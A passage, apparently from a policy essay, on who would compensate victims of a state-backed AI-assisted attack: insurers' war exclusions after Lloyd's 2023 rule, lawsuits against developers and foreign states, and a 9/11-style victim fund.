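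Insurers have since changed their wording. In March 2023, Lloyd's of London began requiring stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, a description close to that of a catastrophic attack. Unlike Merck, whose policies covered its own losses, a developer would need cover for other people's claims, but insurers could add a similar exclusion to that cover. Payment might then depend on attributing the attack, and the insurer might wait months for a government to name the attacker. Legislators who required developers to insure against catastrophes would have to decide whether to include state attacks.

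The victims would probably sue the developer first, since it is the defendant they can reach. If a court assigned the developer only a small share of the blame, they would have to pursue the foreign state for the rest of the damages, and a president could end their suits as part of a diplomatic settlement, as George W. Bush did with Libya. Congress set up a fund in 2015 for Americans who hold judgments against designated state sponsors of terrorism, but the fund has paid only part of what courts awarded.

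Congress could also pay the victims directly. After the September 11 attacks, it created a fund that paid about $7 billion to injured people and bereaved families who gave up their right to sue the airlines. The same law limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage. A similar law after an AI-assisted attack would compensate families much faster than Libya did, but developers that expected one would have less reason to pay for safeguards.
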